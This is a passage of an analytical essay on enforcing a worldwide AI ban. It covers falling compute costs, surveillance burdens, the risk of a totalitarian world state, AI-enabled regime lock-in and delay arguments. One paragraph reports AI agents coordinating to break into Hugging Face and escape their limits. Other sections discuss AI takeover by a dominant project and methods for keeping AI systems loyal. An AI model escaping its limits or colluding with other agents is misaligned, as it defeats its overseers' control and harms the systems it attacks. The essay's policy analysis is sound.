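His figures are three years old, and later estimates are mostly faster. Peter Barnett, who works at MIRI and helped draft its treaty, cites studies from 2024 to 2026 in *The Closing Window* (2026). In these studies, better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Robin Hanson, in *AI pause regs look risky* (2026), estimates that the cost of answering a fixed set of hard questions falls about tenfold a year, with a range of 3 to 30. His estimate includes the effect of cheaper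 hardware, and it covers the cost of using AI rather than training it.

| Assumed fall in cost | Time to undo an elevenfold price rise | Time if the ban slows the fall to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware only, halving every 2.5 years | 8.6 years | 86 years |
| Hardware, plus methods that halve the computing needed every 9 months | 2 years | 20 years |
| Hardware, plus methods improving 3-fold a year | 1.7 years | 17 years |
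| Hardware, plus methods improving 60-fold a year | 6.6 months | 5.5 years |
| Hanson's tenfold a year for everything | 12.5 months | 10 years |

Raising the price of computing further would not help much. Even if a ban made computing a thousand times more expensive, methods that improve threefold a year would cancel the effect in about five years. To hold for decades, a ban would have to slow the improvement in methods.

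A ban would probably slow progress in chips and AI methods somewhat, even without restricting research. Chip makers pay for new factories out of their sales, and they would lose their biggest customers. Developers test many new methods in large training runs, which would be illegal, and companies would have less reason to employ the researchers who invent these methods. MIRI's draft would also outlaw much of the research directly.

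How much this would slow progress is unclear, and the tenth in the table is only an illustration. Matthew Barnett thought that better algorithms came mostly from small experiments and from ideas that researchers share online. Scott Alexander suggested in *Pause For Thought* (2023) that a six-month pause in large training runs might slow algorithmic progress only very slightly, but that pause would have left most research legal. A treaty that closed whole lines of research for 20 years would discourage people from entering the field.

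### From counting chips to watching people

MIRI's treaty relies more on counting chips than on making them expensive, so its success depends on how soon a small hidden cluster could do what now takes a huge one. Suppose that training a dangerous model with today's methods would take 10²⁷ FLOP, or 390,000 H100 chips running for a month.

If methods improved threefold a year, 390 chips could do the same job in a month after about 6.3 years, and a single chip could do it in a year after about nine and a half. If they improved sixtyfold a year, those times would fall to about 20 months and two and a half years. If a research ban slowed progress to a tenth of its speed, a single chip would be enough after about 95 years in the threefold case and 25 in the sixtyfold case. These projections extend short trends far into the future, and some improvements may work only in very large runs.

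Surveillance would have to become more intrusive as the number of chips needed to train a dangerous model fell. Inspectors can find 390,000 chips by visiting large buildings with heavy power lines. They would have to search warehouses and university basements to find 390, and homes to find one. Peter Barnett agrees that controls on computing would probably become unworkable if one consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. A government would not need anything as intrusive as Bostrom's freedom tag until about that stage.

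Controls on research would affect people sooner. Matthew Barnett writes that halting algorithmic progress would take unprecedented monitoring and a police force that suppressed what people ordinarily regard as free speech. Peter Barnett considers milder measures, such as regular interviews with researchers. He points out that relatively few people can advance the frontier, so a government would struggle to recruit many of them into a secret project without anyone noticing.

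The number of officials needed for interviews depends on how many people the authorities include. If two officials spent a day each year on each of the 70,000 people who attend the main AI conferences, the work would take about 640 officials, which a medium-sized agency could manage. Covering three million people with some training in AI would take more than 27,000. Interviews would achieve little if AI systems could do the research themselves, since a few people with a capable model could then replace a large team.

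The falling cost of training AI creates another problem for a ban. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, by Pilz, Heim and Brown, describes two effects: an "access effect", which lets more people train a model of a given quality, and a "performance effect", which lets each developer build a better model for the same money. Without a ban, the largest developers use their savings to stay ahead, so they usually discover dangerous capabilities first and have some time to prepare defences. A ban would keep lawful developers at the permitted level while anyone working in secret caught up.

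### Acting while control is cheap

Matthew Barnett and Peter Barnett accept many of the same facts but recommend opposite policies. Matthew Barnett concludes that people should not campaign for an indefinite ban, because enforcing it would become so burdensome. Peter Barnett concludes that governments should prepare for a ban now, while most of the world's AI computing power is still in relatively few large data centres.

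His main reason is that controlling training is much easier than controlling use. Developers may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a leading model, but they can run it on a few. The largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Training also leaves many copies on different machines, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival government that every copy is gone. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, the falling cost of training hardly matters, because anyone with a copy can run it without training their own.

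Peter Barnett lists 15 developments that could take away the option of restraint, and rates how easily governments could reverse each. He considers refusal to accept inspectors and lobbying by AI companies reversible. He rates five others as almost impossible to reverse: continued algorithmic progress, new kinds of AI that need much less computing, and the creation, release or independent spread of a catastrophically dangerous model. Algorithmic progress is hard to reverse because governments cannot recall a method that thousands of people have read.

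He recommends several measures that would not halt AI development by themselves. Governments would find out where existing chips are and require new ones to carry location trackers that nobody can switch off. They would encourage small customers to rent computing from large data centres instead of buying chips, and use export controls to keep chip-making concentrated. AI companies would have to report on their systems' abilities and might have resident inspectors, as American nuclear plants do. The United States and China would exchange information about their data centres. He cites the START treaties, under which the two Cold War powers inspected each other's nuclear sites, as a precedent for inspection between countries that deeply distrust each other.

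These steps are modest compared with a police state, and they would also be useful to a government that only wanted to slow AI down or enforce safety rules. But they deal with the start of a ban, and Matthew Barnett is worried about what happens thirty years in. Peter Barnett himself thinks restraining AI for more than a few months would probably require some limits on research, but he does not work out how far those limits should go.

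He also admits that nobody can identify the points of no return in advance, so he advises acting early. The same uncertainty could justify adding controls indefinitely, because officials would have no clear sign that they had enough.

### A regulator that keeps expanding

Hanson objects to the word "pause" because it suggests that a solution is near. He sees little reason to expect people's ability to control AI to improve dramatically soon, so the rules would last as long as regulators stayed worried. Their scope would also grow as AI became cheaper. If costs fall tenfold a year, an ability that costs $1 billion today will cost $1 million in three years. An agreement between the United States and China would then have to cover many other countries and firms.

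The regulators would also have to monitor more than specialised AI chips. No clear line separates AI from other software, and agencies tend to expand even when the field they regulate isn't changing. Hanson therefore sees a real risk that an AI agency would come to supervise most computers and programs. He thinks even an agency that regulated only the most powerful systems would in effect require a world government, because it would have authority over so many nations.

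His tenfold figure may overstate how fast costs would fall under a ban. Developers often make a cheap model by training it on a larger model's answers, and a ban would stop the supply of new large models. His point about scope is harder to answer, because falling costs would give the agency a good reason to expand, besides the usual bureaucratic ones.

Hanson adds that regulation works better when it responds to concrete harm than to vague fears. At least one concrete case had occurred by the time he wrote. AFP's *Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack says report* (August 2026) described how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack shows that AI systems can escape their limits and work together, although this is far from taking over the world.

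He also argues that people mostly learn to control things by working with them, so preventing powerful AI from existing would slow the research meant to make it safe. One reader replied that companies are already neglecting safety methods they know about because they are rushing, and attributed nearly half the risk of an unregulated race to foolish mistakes. If that is right, a short pause could help even without new discoveries.

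### Fears of a permanent tyranny

In the 2023 debate over pausing AI development, the AI researcher Nora Belrose opposed a pause. She thought governments would probably fail to make it worldwide, and that if they succeeded, enforcing it would create an unacceptable risk of permanent global tyranny. For the second claim she referred readers to Matthew Barnett. The two claims are consistent, but the more likely a ban is to fail, the less likely it is to lead to tyranny. If a ban had a 90 per cent chance of breaking down, and a 20 per cent chance of producing a tyranny if it held, the added risk of tyranny would be 2 per cent, which many people would still think too high.

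One reader of Matthew Barnett's essay thought the risk even smaller, because people and states would almost certainly give up the ban rather than live under a police state. Barnett replied that about 26 per cent of the world's population already lived in closed autocracies. His figure shows that totalitarian government is a real possibility within countries, but not that rival governments would merge into one to save a treaty. It seems more likely that they would let the treaty lapse, as the reader predicted.

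The investor Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and the surveillance company Palantir, argued more broadly that people who want to limit technology threaten to bring about global totalitarian rule. He did so in four private lectures that began in San Francisco in September 2025, according to AFP's *Tech billionaire Thiel says Greta Thunberg servant of 'Antichrist'* (2025). He expects the Antichrist to win power by talking constantly about catastrophe and promising "peace and safety", and then to stop all science. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) reports that he named Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the climate activist Greta Thunberg among those who argue for "world government to stop science". Bostrom does not belong on that list, because he rejects a general halt.

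Thiel and Matthew Barnett also draw opposite lessons from taxation. Matthew Barnett takes the survival of tax havens as evidence that governments cannot coordinate. Thiel complains that tax treaties, financial surveillance and sanctions have made it hard to hide money, and sees in them the beginnings of a world government. Both describe something real, since companies still use havens legally, but the United States has used its power over international banking to make secret accounts much harder to keep. A country with similar power over the supply of chips might enforce an AI ban on many other countries without governing them.

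Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, reports that by July 2026 Thiel counted coordinated AI moratoriums among the institutions a future tyrant could use. Lichtenberg objects that Thiel's Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate his businesses, and that calling regulators servants of the Antichrist makes it impossible to discuss a particular rule in good faith. Thiel's financial interest does not make him wrong, but in these accounts he says little about how a treaty on AI chips would grow into control over all science, which Matthew Barnett at least tries to explain. *Reason* magazine notes that the columnist Ross Douthat has suggested to Thiel that a future tyrant could use Palantir's own technology.

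### A ban that ends when the problem is solved

Supporters of a pause reply that it need only last until researchers have made advanced AI safe. In the discussion of Matthew Barnett's essay, one supporter suggested that experts could approve each kind of system once they were convinced it was safe, while the ban on the others continued. Another thought a pause of several decades would be worthwhile even if it gave only a 20 per cent chance of being 80 per cent sure that advanced AI was safe.

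Matthew Barnett doubts that companies could prove a system safe within decades, or perhaps centuries. That is a good objection to a rule demanding strict proof, but regulators approve aircraft and medicines on weaker evidence. Researchers would also have more to study during a ban than he assumed, because the models available in 2026 are much more capable than GPT-4, the leading model when he wrote. But researchers could not test their methods on systems more powerful than the ban allowed, so governments would eventually have to decide whether to allow such systems without being certain they were safe.

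Governments could require the ban to lapse on a fixed date unless they voted to renew it, which would make every extension a public decision. An expiry date would not guarantee that the ban ended. Germany's moratorium on nuclear energy also had a fixed term, but the government then decided to phase out nuclear power.

### Why falling costs matter most

Matthew Barnett's conclusion depends on a long ban, falling costs and a strong incentive to cheat. Countries have had a strong incentive to build nuclear weapons for eighty years, yet few have them and no police force searches ordinary homes for plutonium, mainly because bomb material is so hard to make. If training advanced AI stayed as demanding as it is now, governments could probably enforce even a long ban by inspecting one another's data centres.

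If training became cheap, the incentives of governments would matter much less, because a small group anywhere could break the ban. The argument therefore depends mostly on falling costs, and a ban's length matters mainly because it gives costs time to fall. The biggest uncertainty is how much a ban on research would slow improvements in methods. Matthew Barnett is probably right about a ban meant to last a century. His argument is much weaker against a ban of about ten years with effective limits on research, provided the ban begins while training still needs large data centres and before anyone has built a model that can do the research.

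## A totalitarian world state: would it last, and would it stop technology?

Matthew Barnett feared that a ban on AI lasting more than a few decades would require a world government and perhaps a global police state. Such a state could stop technology permanently only if it lasted and its rulers kept wanting to stop it, and either condition might fail. A regime that closed every laboratory but collapsed after sixty years would only have delayed development. If the rulers instead kept improving their machines, the regime could last ten thousand years, a calamity for its subjects, without halting technology.

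### Caplan's succession problem

Bryan Caplan, in "The totalitarian threat", a chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), thinks the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century could have lasted much longer with better luck. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home and fell only to foreign armies, in a war his own generals had been reluctant to risk. Stalin and Mao Zedong ruled until they died. Poor results did not bring down communist rule. It was very secure while both men were starving millions of people, and conditions were comparatively good by the time reforms began.

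The regimes changed when new leaders took over. Khrushchev kept Stalin's institutions but killed far fewer people and released most of the prisoners in the labour camps. After Mao's death in 1976, Deng Xiaoping restored something close to private farming in China. Mikhail Gorbachev took over the Soviet Union in 1985, and his moderate reforms got out of control within six years. Caplan thinks more careful regimes could have prevented these changes. The Soviet leadership could have considered only hardliners for the top job, and Mao could have had Deng killed.

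Senior officials lost faith largely because they could see how much richer and happier people were elsewhere. A regime can prevent this by cutting off contact with the outside world, as North Korea and communist Albania did. But a closed country cannot borrow foreign ideas, so its economy and weapons fall behind, and eventually its neighbours can remove the regime at little risk to themselves. A totalitarian ruler therefore has to choose between successors who may stop believing in the system and a country too weak to defend itself.

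A world state would escape this dilemma. Its future leaders would have no freer country to visit, and it could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Caplan adds that stagnation might make it safer, because officials can reject all change more easily than they can work out which changes are dangerous.

North Korea shows that a closed state can last a long time even with a rich neighbour. The Kim family has passed on power twice, in 1994 and 2011, without loosening its control much. Caplan allows that isolation might work for a few generations, and North Korea is only in its third. It also has nuclear weapons to protect it.

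### What the 5 per cent means

Caplan gives a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and then last for at least a thousand. He admits that this figure involves a lot of guesswork, and also estimates how the chance would change under different conditions.

| Condition | Caplan's probability |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Cheap, accurate genetic tests for personality, with parents free to decide how to use them | 3% |
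| The same tests, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall in the next thousand years | 0.1% |
| The number of independent countries falls to one | 25% |

Almost all of the risk comes from political unification. Caplan's figures also imply that he sees at most about a 20 per cent chance of the number of countries falling to one, since 20 per cent of 25 per cent is already the full 5 per cent. In a 2008 Econlib blog post, he wrote that a totalitarian world order was probably more likely than most people think.

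If each leader ruled for 20 years, a totalitarian regime would need about 50 successful handovers to last a thousand years. With a 95 per cent chance that each new leader was as committed as the last, the chance of 50 in a row would be under 8 per cent. Even if a world government were certain to become totalitarian, Caplan's estimate of 25 per cent would require each handover to have a chance of success above 97 per cent. The estimate looks too high unless technology could improve those odds.

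Caplan expects that new technology could help a totalitarian regime last. He thinks better surveillance of the public would add little, because the Soviet Union after Stalin kept people afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. Hidden sceptics inside the party were the greater danger to the regime. Brain scans might expose such people, and genetic tests might keep them out of the party. Longer lives would also help, by making handovers of power rarer. If each leader ruled for 200 years, there would be only about five handovers in a millennium, and a regime with a 95 per cent chance of surviving each one would have a 77 per cent chance of surviving them all.

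The career-advice charity 80,000 Hours gives a lower figure over a shorter period. Its *Risks of stable totalitarianism* estimates a 25 per cent chance that technology, particularly AI, will make permanent rule possible over roughly the next century, a 25 per cent chance that someone will then try to achieve it, and a 5 per cent chance that they will succeed. Multiplying these gives about 0.3 per cent.

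If the risk stayed the same for ten centuries, it would add up to about 3 per cent, fairly close to Caplan's figure. But Caplan counts only a world government, while 80,000 Hours includes a regime that entrenches itself in one large country. He also expects countries to unite gradually over centuries, whereas 80,000 Hours is mostly worried about AI. The similar totals are therefore weak evidence that either is right. Raising the chance of success from 5 to 20 per cent would take 80,000 Hours' estimate above 1 per cent, and nobody has good evidence for choosing between 5 and 20.

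### Slow union or sudden dominance

Caplan expects any world government to begin democratically. Regional unions like the European Union might merge, or a world environmental agency might take over so much economic policy that it became a government. Bostrom suggested to him that one country might instead use a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology to subdue the rest. Caplan thought this highly implausible because, with modern communications, the country could not keep its monopoly on the technology for long enough.

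Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note the research organisation describes as work in progress, takes the sudden route more seriously. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that can do any intellectual work a human can. Whoever controlled the first AGI project would decide whose instructions its systems followed. If those systems improved themselves very quickly, the project might build an army and stop anyone else from catching up.

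Whether this could happen depends on how fast AI improves, how long the improvement lasts and how much the leader relies on outside suppliers. A lead of about six months, like the one Scher and colleagues thought American companies had over China in 2025, is too short to conquer the world at any ordinary pace of progress, so Caplan's objection still has force. The objection would fail if AI systems could do decades of research in those six months.

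To reduce the risk of autocracy, Forethought would prefer the project to belong to a coalition of democracies, with fixed voting weights and an agreement to renegotiate its powers after some years. This would be safer than control by one company or one government. However, an interim authority with overwhelming power might refuse to step down, and nobody outside it could force it to.

Even under a democratic world government, people would lack a common protection against bad rulers because, as the Cato Institute points out, they could not "vote with their feet" by moving to another country. Inventors would also be unable to take a banned idea across a border, as Europe's political divisions often allowed them to do.

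### How AI could preserve a regime

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman make the most detailed case that a regime could last almost indefinitely. They argue that AGI would allow an institution to pursue nearly any set of goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They claim only that this would be feasible, and say little about how likely anyone is to attempt it. They assume that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution and give it the means to defend itself.

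Such a regime would first have to preserve its founders' goals. A written constitution cannot cover every new situation, and nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think of a modern technology. But a regime could store an AI system that understood what its founders wanted, and ask it to judge new cases. If scientists learned to copy human brains into computers, the regime could store the founders themselves.

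Computers can preserve this information very accurately by keeping several copies and correcting any that disagree with the majority. Suppose each copy of one digit has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong at each check. With three copies, the majority would be wrong about once in 3,400 checks, and with eleven, about once in 2 billion. If the copies were on different continents, the information would also survive a local earthquake or fire. Majority correction works only if the errors are independent, so it would not fix a flaw shared by every copy.

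The regime would then need loyal staff. Soldiers can mutiny and officials can plot, but AI systems could replace them all. Finnveden and colleagues assume that researchers can learn to make these systems reliably pursue their rulers' goals. They think this is easier for a dominant regime than for a company in a competitive market, because the regime could ban rival systems and use slow, expensive methods to check its own. The attack on Hugging Face showed that developers in 2026 were still far from making AI systems this reliable.

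Loyal systems might also change as they learned about the world. To prevent this, the regime could regularly reset its AI workers to an earlier state. For an important decision, it could restart several copies of the original system, present the facts to each in a different order and see whether they agreed. Other systems could supervise the workers and inspect their internal computations. If an argument kept changing the systems' values, the regime could forbid them to consider it. In the extreme case, it could stop all philosophy and then all technological progress, so that the systems never faced a situation their founders had not foreseen.

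Finally, the regime would have to suppress its opponents. In the most extreme version, one AI system would watch each person all the time. The paper gives a 2022 price of about $10 an hour for enough computing power to match a human brain, or $87,600 per person per year. For 8.3 billion people, that would be about $730 trillion a year, or six times world output. The price would have to fall about 600-fold for the total to reach 1 per cent of output. At the historical rates the paper cites, between 6-fold and 300-fold a decade, this would take 11 to 36 years.

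Finnveden and colleagues think a regime could manage with much less surveillance than this. It would mainly have to stop people from making weapons of mass destruction, building a rival power or escaping into space.

### How strong the lock-in argument is

Finnveden and colleagues are most confident that such a regime could preserve information and defeat opponents, and less confident that its AI systems would stay loyal. They know of no convincing reason why loyalty must eventually fail, but they cannot rule out every cause. To last for millions of years, a regime would have to avoid even very rare failures. Lasting for a few centuries would be much easier, and no totalitarian regime has yet lasted that long.

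They are also less sure than Caplan that succession is the main problem. They cite an unpublished analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that without ageing, the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer. This suggests that most dictators lose power for other reasons. But the average is a poor guide to dictators like Stalin and Mao, who faced no serious threat at home and ruled until they died. AI soldiers and officials would also protect a dictator from many of the other threats, such as coups.

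Distance could become a problem if the regime expanded into space. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) notes that news of a crime in one galaxy might take millions of years to reach the next. It proposes that every probe leaving the Solar System carry a superintelligent "nightwatchman", which would stop colonists from seizing other people's resources, causing enormous suffering or building anything that could destroy the universe. The nightwatchman would remain more powerful than the colony and would allow new probes to leave only if they carried a copy of it.

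This is a proposal for minimal government, and Forethought would probably oppose it without strong guarantees that the nightwatchmen would enforce only those few rules. But a totalitarian state could use the same method to stop its colonies from becoming rivals. Forethought concedes that its plan would be a form of lock-in and that identical nightwatchmen might all share the same bug. Using different designs would reduce this danger but make it more likely that at least one was faulty. If each design had a 1 per cent chance of a serious flaw, there would be a 63 per cent chance that at least one of 100 designs had one.

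### Regimes that would stop technology

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) describes a world state that stops technological development. In this scenario of a "misguided world government", a fundamentalist religious or ecological movement comes to power everywhere and uses advanced surveillance or mind control to prevent revolt. Humanity survives but never develops further. Bostrom presented this as one possible kind of disaster, not as a prediction. Caplan similarly worries that extreme pessimism about the environment could be used to justify a "Green totalitarianism".

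These movements would stop technology because they thought it wrong or dangerous. The ruler in Acemoglu and Robinson's model might change his mind once he felt safe, but a government that believed technology was sinful would have no reason to.

In *The Scientific Outlook* (1931), the philosopher Bertrand Russell instead imagined a world government of scientific experts with a monopoly on modern weapons, propaganda and education. It would teach ordinary people to be obedient and contented, and the ruling class to take the initiative and improve technology. Members of that class could propose new techniques but could not question the value of science or the division of society into workers and experts. Russell concluded that such a society, in its pure form, would be incompatible with the pursuit of truth.

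Russell's experts do not want to halt technological development, but they might do so by accident. If a government permits only research that serves its existing aims, scientists may improve machines for decades without making the discoveries that the next generation of machines would depend on. Popper's argument suggests the same, but a dictatorship might avoid this problem by tolerating some disagreement among its experts, as the Soviet Union did in its weapons laboratories.

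In George Orwell's novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949), three totalitarian states, Oceania, Eurasia and Eastasia, fight a war that none of them can win. The official language of Oceania has no word for science, and farmers have gone back to horse-drawn ploughs. Research continues only on weapons and on ways to control people, such as reading their thoughts. The rulers keep everyone poor because comfortable and educated people would see that they did not need rulers. The war maintains this poverty by using up whatever the factories produce.

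Oceania therefore still has a small research programme. One of its officials looks forward to ending even that, and says in a passage Caplan quotes, "When we are omnipotent we shall have no more need of science." He treats research as necessary only while a state has enemies, so a world state could end it.

Caplan thinks Orwell's three states could be quite stable, because each would have to keep up only with two other stagnant countries, and none of their leaders would ever see a free country. But any of them could gain a great deal by secretly improving its weapons. In the novel, their weapons projects never succeed. Real governments would be less likely to keep failing for generations. If one succeeded, it might conquer the others and create a single totalitarian world state.

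### Regimes that would keep it

A world dictator would still have many reasons to want new technology. Better surveillance and weapons would protect him from rebels, even if he had no foreign enemies. He would also grow old, and if he feared death, he would be unlikely to close every medical laboratory. According to 80,000 Hours, Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan spent millions in public money on life extension, which produced little more than a yogurt drink, and Kim Il-sung, the founder of North Korea, funded longevity research and received blood transfusions from young Koreans.

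If AI made a regime impossible to overthrow, its leaders would be as secure as the most entrenched elites in Acemoglu and Robinson's model, and could allow new industries without much danger. The tools that would let them halt technology permanently would thus remove one of the main motives for doing so. The exceptions would be leaders who opposed technology on principle and an AI system with permanent instructions from such leaders.

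A regime could also keep progress for itself. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* proposes a superintelligent AI that would keep the peace between countries and prevent anyone from building an equally powerful system outside its control. It would keep improving itself, so it could raise the limit on how powerful other systems could safely be. The major powers could agree to change or retire it. A dictator could adopt the same arrangement without such safeguards, keeping everyone else permanently behind while his own technology advanced.

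Selective control of this kind is much closer to what past regimes have done. Stalin outlawed genetics but built an atomic bomb, and North Korea gives its people phones that monitor them. A world state would have fewer reasons than either to make weapons, but it could still separate technologies that helped it rule from those that helped its subjects resist.

### Needing the technology to ban it

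A regime that halted all technological development today would not yet have most of the tools that might let it last for thousands of years. It would have to rely on human police and officials, and it would face a dangerous handover of power every few decades. Even if AI systems were good enough to watch each person, using them that way would cost several times what the world produces, and the cost would fall only if somebody continued to improve computers.

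If the regime waited until it had those tools, it would have allowed people to develop AGI, the technology that many supporters of a halt most want to prevent. AGI might also speed up research in every other field before the regime could stop it. A halt would therefore be hard to sustain without those tools, but by the time the regime had them, there would be less development left to stop.

One way out would be for the regime to freeze civilian technology but let a few trusted experts in government laboratories work on surveillance and AI. But under Bostrom's completion conjecture, their research might eventually produce the forbidden capabilities too. The experts would also be dangerous to the regime, since they would understand its defences better than anyone else.

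Alternatively, the regime could develop AI first and then halt everything. This might work because, as Finnveden and colleagues suggest, AI systems would have little to learn in a world that never changed, so their values would be less likely to drift. Stopping technology would then make the regime more stable, which would in turn keep technology stopped.

Even then, the regime would have to keep using advanced technology. Computer chips wear out, so it would have to maintain chip factories for as long as it lasted. An AI system that could run those factories could probably also improve them, and only its goals would keep it from doing so. The halt would then depend almost entirely on the AI keeping those goals, which is the least certain part of the argument. If its goals changed, it could resume development very quickly.

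A regime might also do without advanced tools, as the Tokugawa did. But the Tokugawa were controlling one craft in one country, and few of their subjects had any use for a better gun. A worldwide ban on invention would have to stop farmers, doctors and factory managers from making improvements that would benefit them immediately. Human officials might suppress organised research for a long time, but stopping everyone from tinkering would be much harder.

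A permanent halt near today's level of technology therefore seems the least likely, because it would require the most control from a regime with the weakest tools. A halt after AGI is easier to imagine, although the world would by then be far more advanced than it is today.

### How a world state could fall apart

No state has ruled the world, but several empires have faced few serious rivals and still collapsed from within. The Qin dynasty unified China in 221 BC and imposed unusually strict laws. When its first emperor died in 210 BC, a eunuch and the chief minister forged an order that made his eldest son kill himself, and put a weaker son on the throne. Revolts broke out the next year. According to the historian Sima Qian, the first rebels were conscripts who revolted because rain had delayed them and they expected to be executed for arriving late. The dynasty fell within four years of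 the first emperor's death.

The Mongol Empire came closer to ruling the world. According to 80,000 Hours, at its peak it held about a fifth of the world's land and 30 per cent of its people. After the ruler Möngke died in 1259, two of his brothers fought over the throne, and the empire broke into separate states that sometimes fought each other. A world state would also have generals and governors who controlled large territories, and a disputed succession would give them a reason to choose sides.

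Corruption would weaken a ban on technology even if the state survived. A local official could make a fortune by selling permission to use a forbidden machine, and his superiors could take a share. In a world of many countries, rulers have some reason to punish corruption, because it can make them lose wars. A world state could tolerate it for much longer, so its laws might remain in place while fewer and fewer people obeyed them.

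The state might also lose the ability to understand its own problems. Caplan points out that people in totalitarian regimes are afraid to report bad news because a warning can sound like disloyalty. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. Caplan adds that such regimes can respond powerfully to dangers they take seriously, as the Soviet bomb project showed. But effort alone will not defeat a new crop disease or epidemic if the government has stopped the research that might have produced a cure.

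Disasters do not necessarily bring down a regime, however. By Caplan's figures, about 30 million people starved during China's Great Leap Forward, yet Mao stayed in power. A world state's failures would threaten it even less, because no foreign army could exploit them. Incompetence would probably destroy such a state only if it also divided the ruling party or left the soldiers unpaid.

Secession looks like a greater threat to a technological halt. Suppose a world state had 50 provinces, and each had one chance in a thousand per decade of breaking away successfully. The chance that at least one would do so within a century would be about 39 per cent. Caplan sees every additional country as a danger to a totalitarian order, because one of them might liberalise and make the rest look bad. A breakaway province would have an urgent reason to resume research, since better weapons would be its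 best protection against a much larger state. The world state would then have to resume research too, or risk defeat.

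## What a halt would do to humanity's long-run path

A worldwide halt that ended after a century, perhaps because a province broke away or an heir changed his mind, might make almost no difference a million years later. But it might permanently change humanity's path if the regime had shaped the values of the people who restarted research. Philosophers disagree about how much humanity would lose from a delay, partly because they have different kinds of halt in mind.

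### Four outcomes

The mildest outcome is a delay, after which people develop the same technologies in the same order and use them for much the same purposes. A halt could instead change the order, so that a defence exists before the weapon it counters, or the reverse. It could also become permanent, so that humanity survives but never develops the technology it could have. Finally, development could resume under a different regime or set of values, which would shape what the technology was used for.

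| Outcome | Signs during the halt | Signs afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Plain delay | Published conditions for ending it; universities still train people in the field | Research resumes under similar institutions |
| Changed order | Some fields advance while others stand still | Defences exist that would otherwise have come later |
| Permanent stagnation | Officials renew the ban without saying what would end it; skills and factories disappear | None, because the halt never ends |
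| Different regime or values | Schools and police take on tasks unrelated to the ban | People want different things from the technology |

A delay and permanent stagnation can look identical for generations, so an observer would have to judge by whether anyone was preserving a way to end the halt. The short 1974 pause in recombinant DNA research was close to a plain delay. Soviet genetics also restarted, but by then a generation of biologists had been trained under Lysenko's followers.

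Evidence that a regime changes what people want is harder to interpret. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett points to East Germany, whose citizens remained more likely to vote for socialist politicians long after reunification. He fears that distrust and corruption created by enforcing a ban could persist in the same way. But comparing the two Germanies doesn't isolate the regime's effect. The economists Sascha Becker, Lukas Mergele and Ludger Woessmann showed in 2020 that the two regions already differed before the war, and that about a fifth of the East's population fled west before the Berlin Wall went up. East Germans also rejoined a larger, freer country in 1990, and there would be no such country to join after a totalitarian world state.

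### Changing the order

Halting all research does not improve the order in which technologies arrive. Suppose that an engineered virus will become possible in 20 years and a cheap vaccine against it in 30, and that each year in between carries a 2 per cent chance of a disastrous attack. The chance of disaster over those ten years is about 18 per cent. A 15-year halt to all research delays both the virus and the vaccine, so the ten-year gap remains. Delaying only the virus by 15 years removes the gap, because the vaccine then arrives five years before the virus.

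This is the reasoning behind differential technological development, which Bostrom recommends. The strategy requires somebody to know in advance which technologies are dangerous and which are protective, and many are both. Research on how viruses spread, for example, helps both people who make vaccines and people who make weapons.

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* considers whether it would be better to develop brain emulation before AI. Emulation means scanning a human brain and running a copy on a computer. *Superintelligence 27*, a forum summary of that part of the book, reports that promoting emulation looks better to someone who doubts that ordinary humans can work out how to control a superintelligent AI, but worse to someone who worries about a "second transition", in which people would face the dangers of emulation and then those of AI.

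The risk that emulation adds can be close to the risk it removes. If AI alone carried a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe, and emulation carried 10 per cent but produced researchers who cut the later AI risk to 8 per cent, the total risk would fall to about 17 per cent. If they cut it only to 12 per cent, the total would rise to about 21 per cent. A planner would have to predict, decades ahead, whether the later risk would be 8 or 12 per cent.

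A totalitarian ruler could set the order in which technologies are developed, but he would choose it to protect his rule. Any benefit to humanity would be accidental, unless the technology he feared most was also the most dangerous to everyone else.

### Why ten million years might be a small price

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) argues that even an enormous delay in settling space could be worthwhile if it made humanity slightly safer. He first estimates how many lives a delay would lose. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has roughly 10¹³ stars. If an average star could support 10 billion people, the supercluster could hold 10²³ at a time. Each second of delay therefore loses more than ten trillion possible lives. If people could exist as computer simulations, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

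Bostrom concludes from these figures that reducing existential risk matters more than advancing technology quickly, because extinction would lose all of those lives, while a delay would lose only the earliest ones. Galaxies last for billions of years. Suppose a civilisation that spread among them lasted one billion years, each equally valuable. A delay of 10 million years would lose 1 per cent of the total value. Raising humanity's chance of becoming such a civilisation from 99 to 100 per cent would make up for that loss. Raising it from 50 to 51 per cent would make up for a delay of almost 20 million years, because it would increase the expected total by 2 per cent. Bostrom writes that one percentage point less existential risk is worth a delay of "over 10 million years".

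The figure is best read as a measure of how much delay a gain in safety is worth. An actual delay of 10 million years would itself be very dangerous. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, which suggests a natural extinction risk of about one in a million per year. At that rate, humanity would have about one chance in 22,000 of surviving the delay. Unless the annual risk stayed below about one in a billion, the delay would cancel the one-percentage-point gain in safety it was meant to achieve.

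### The premises Matthew Barnett rejects

Matthew Barnett finds four assumptions in Bostrom's argument and thinks none of them overwhelmingly compelling. They do different amounts of work.

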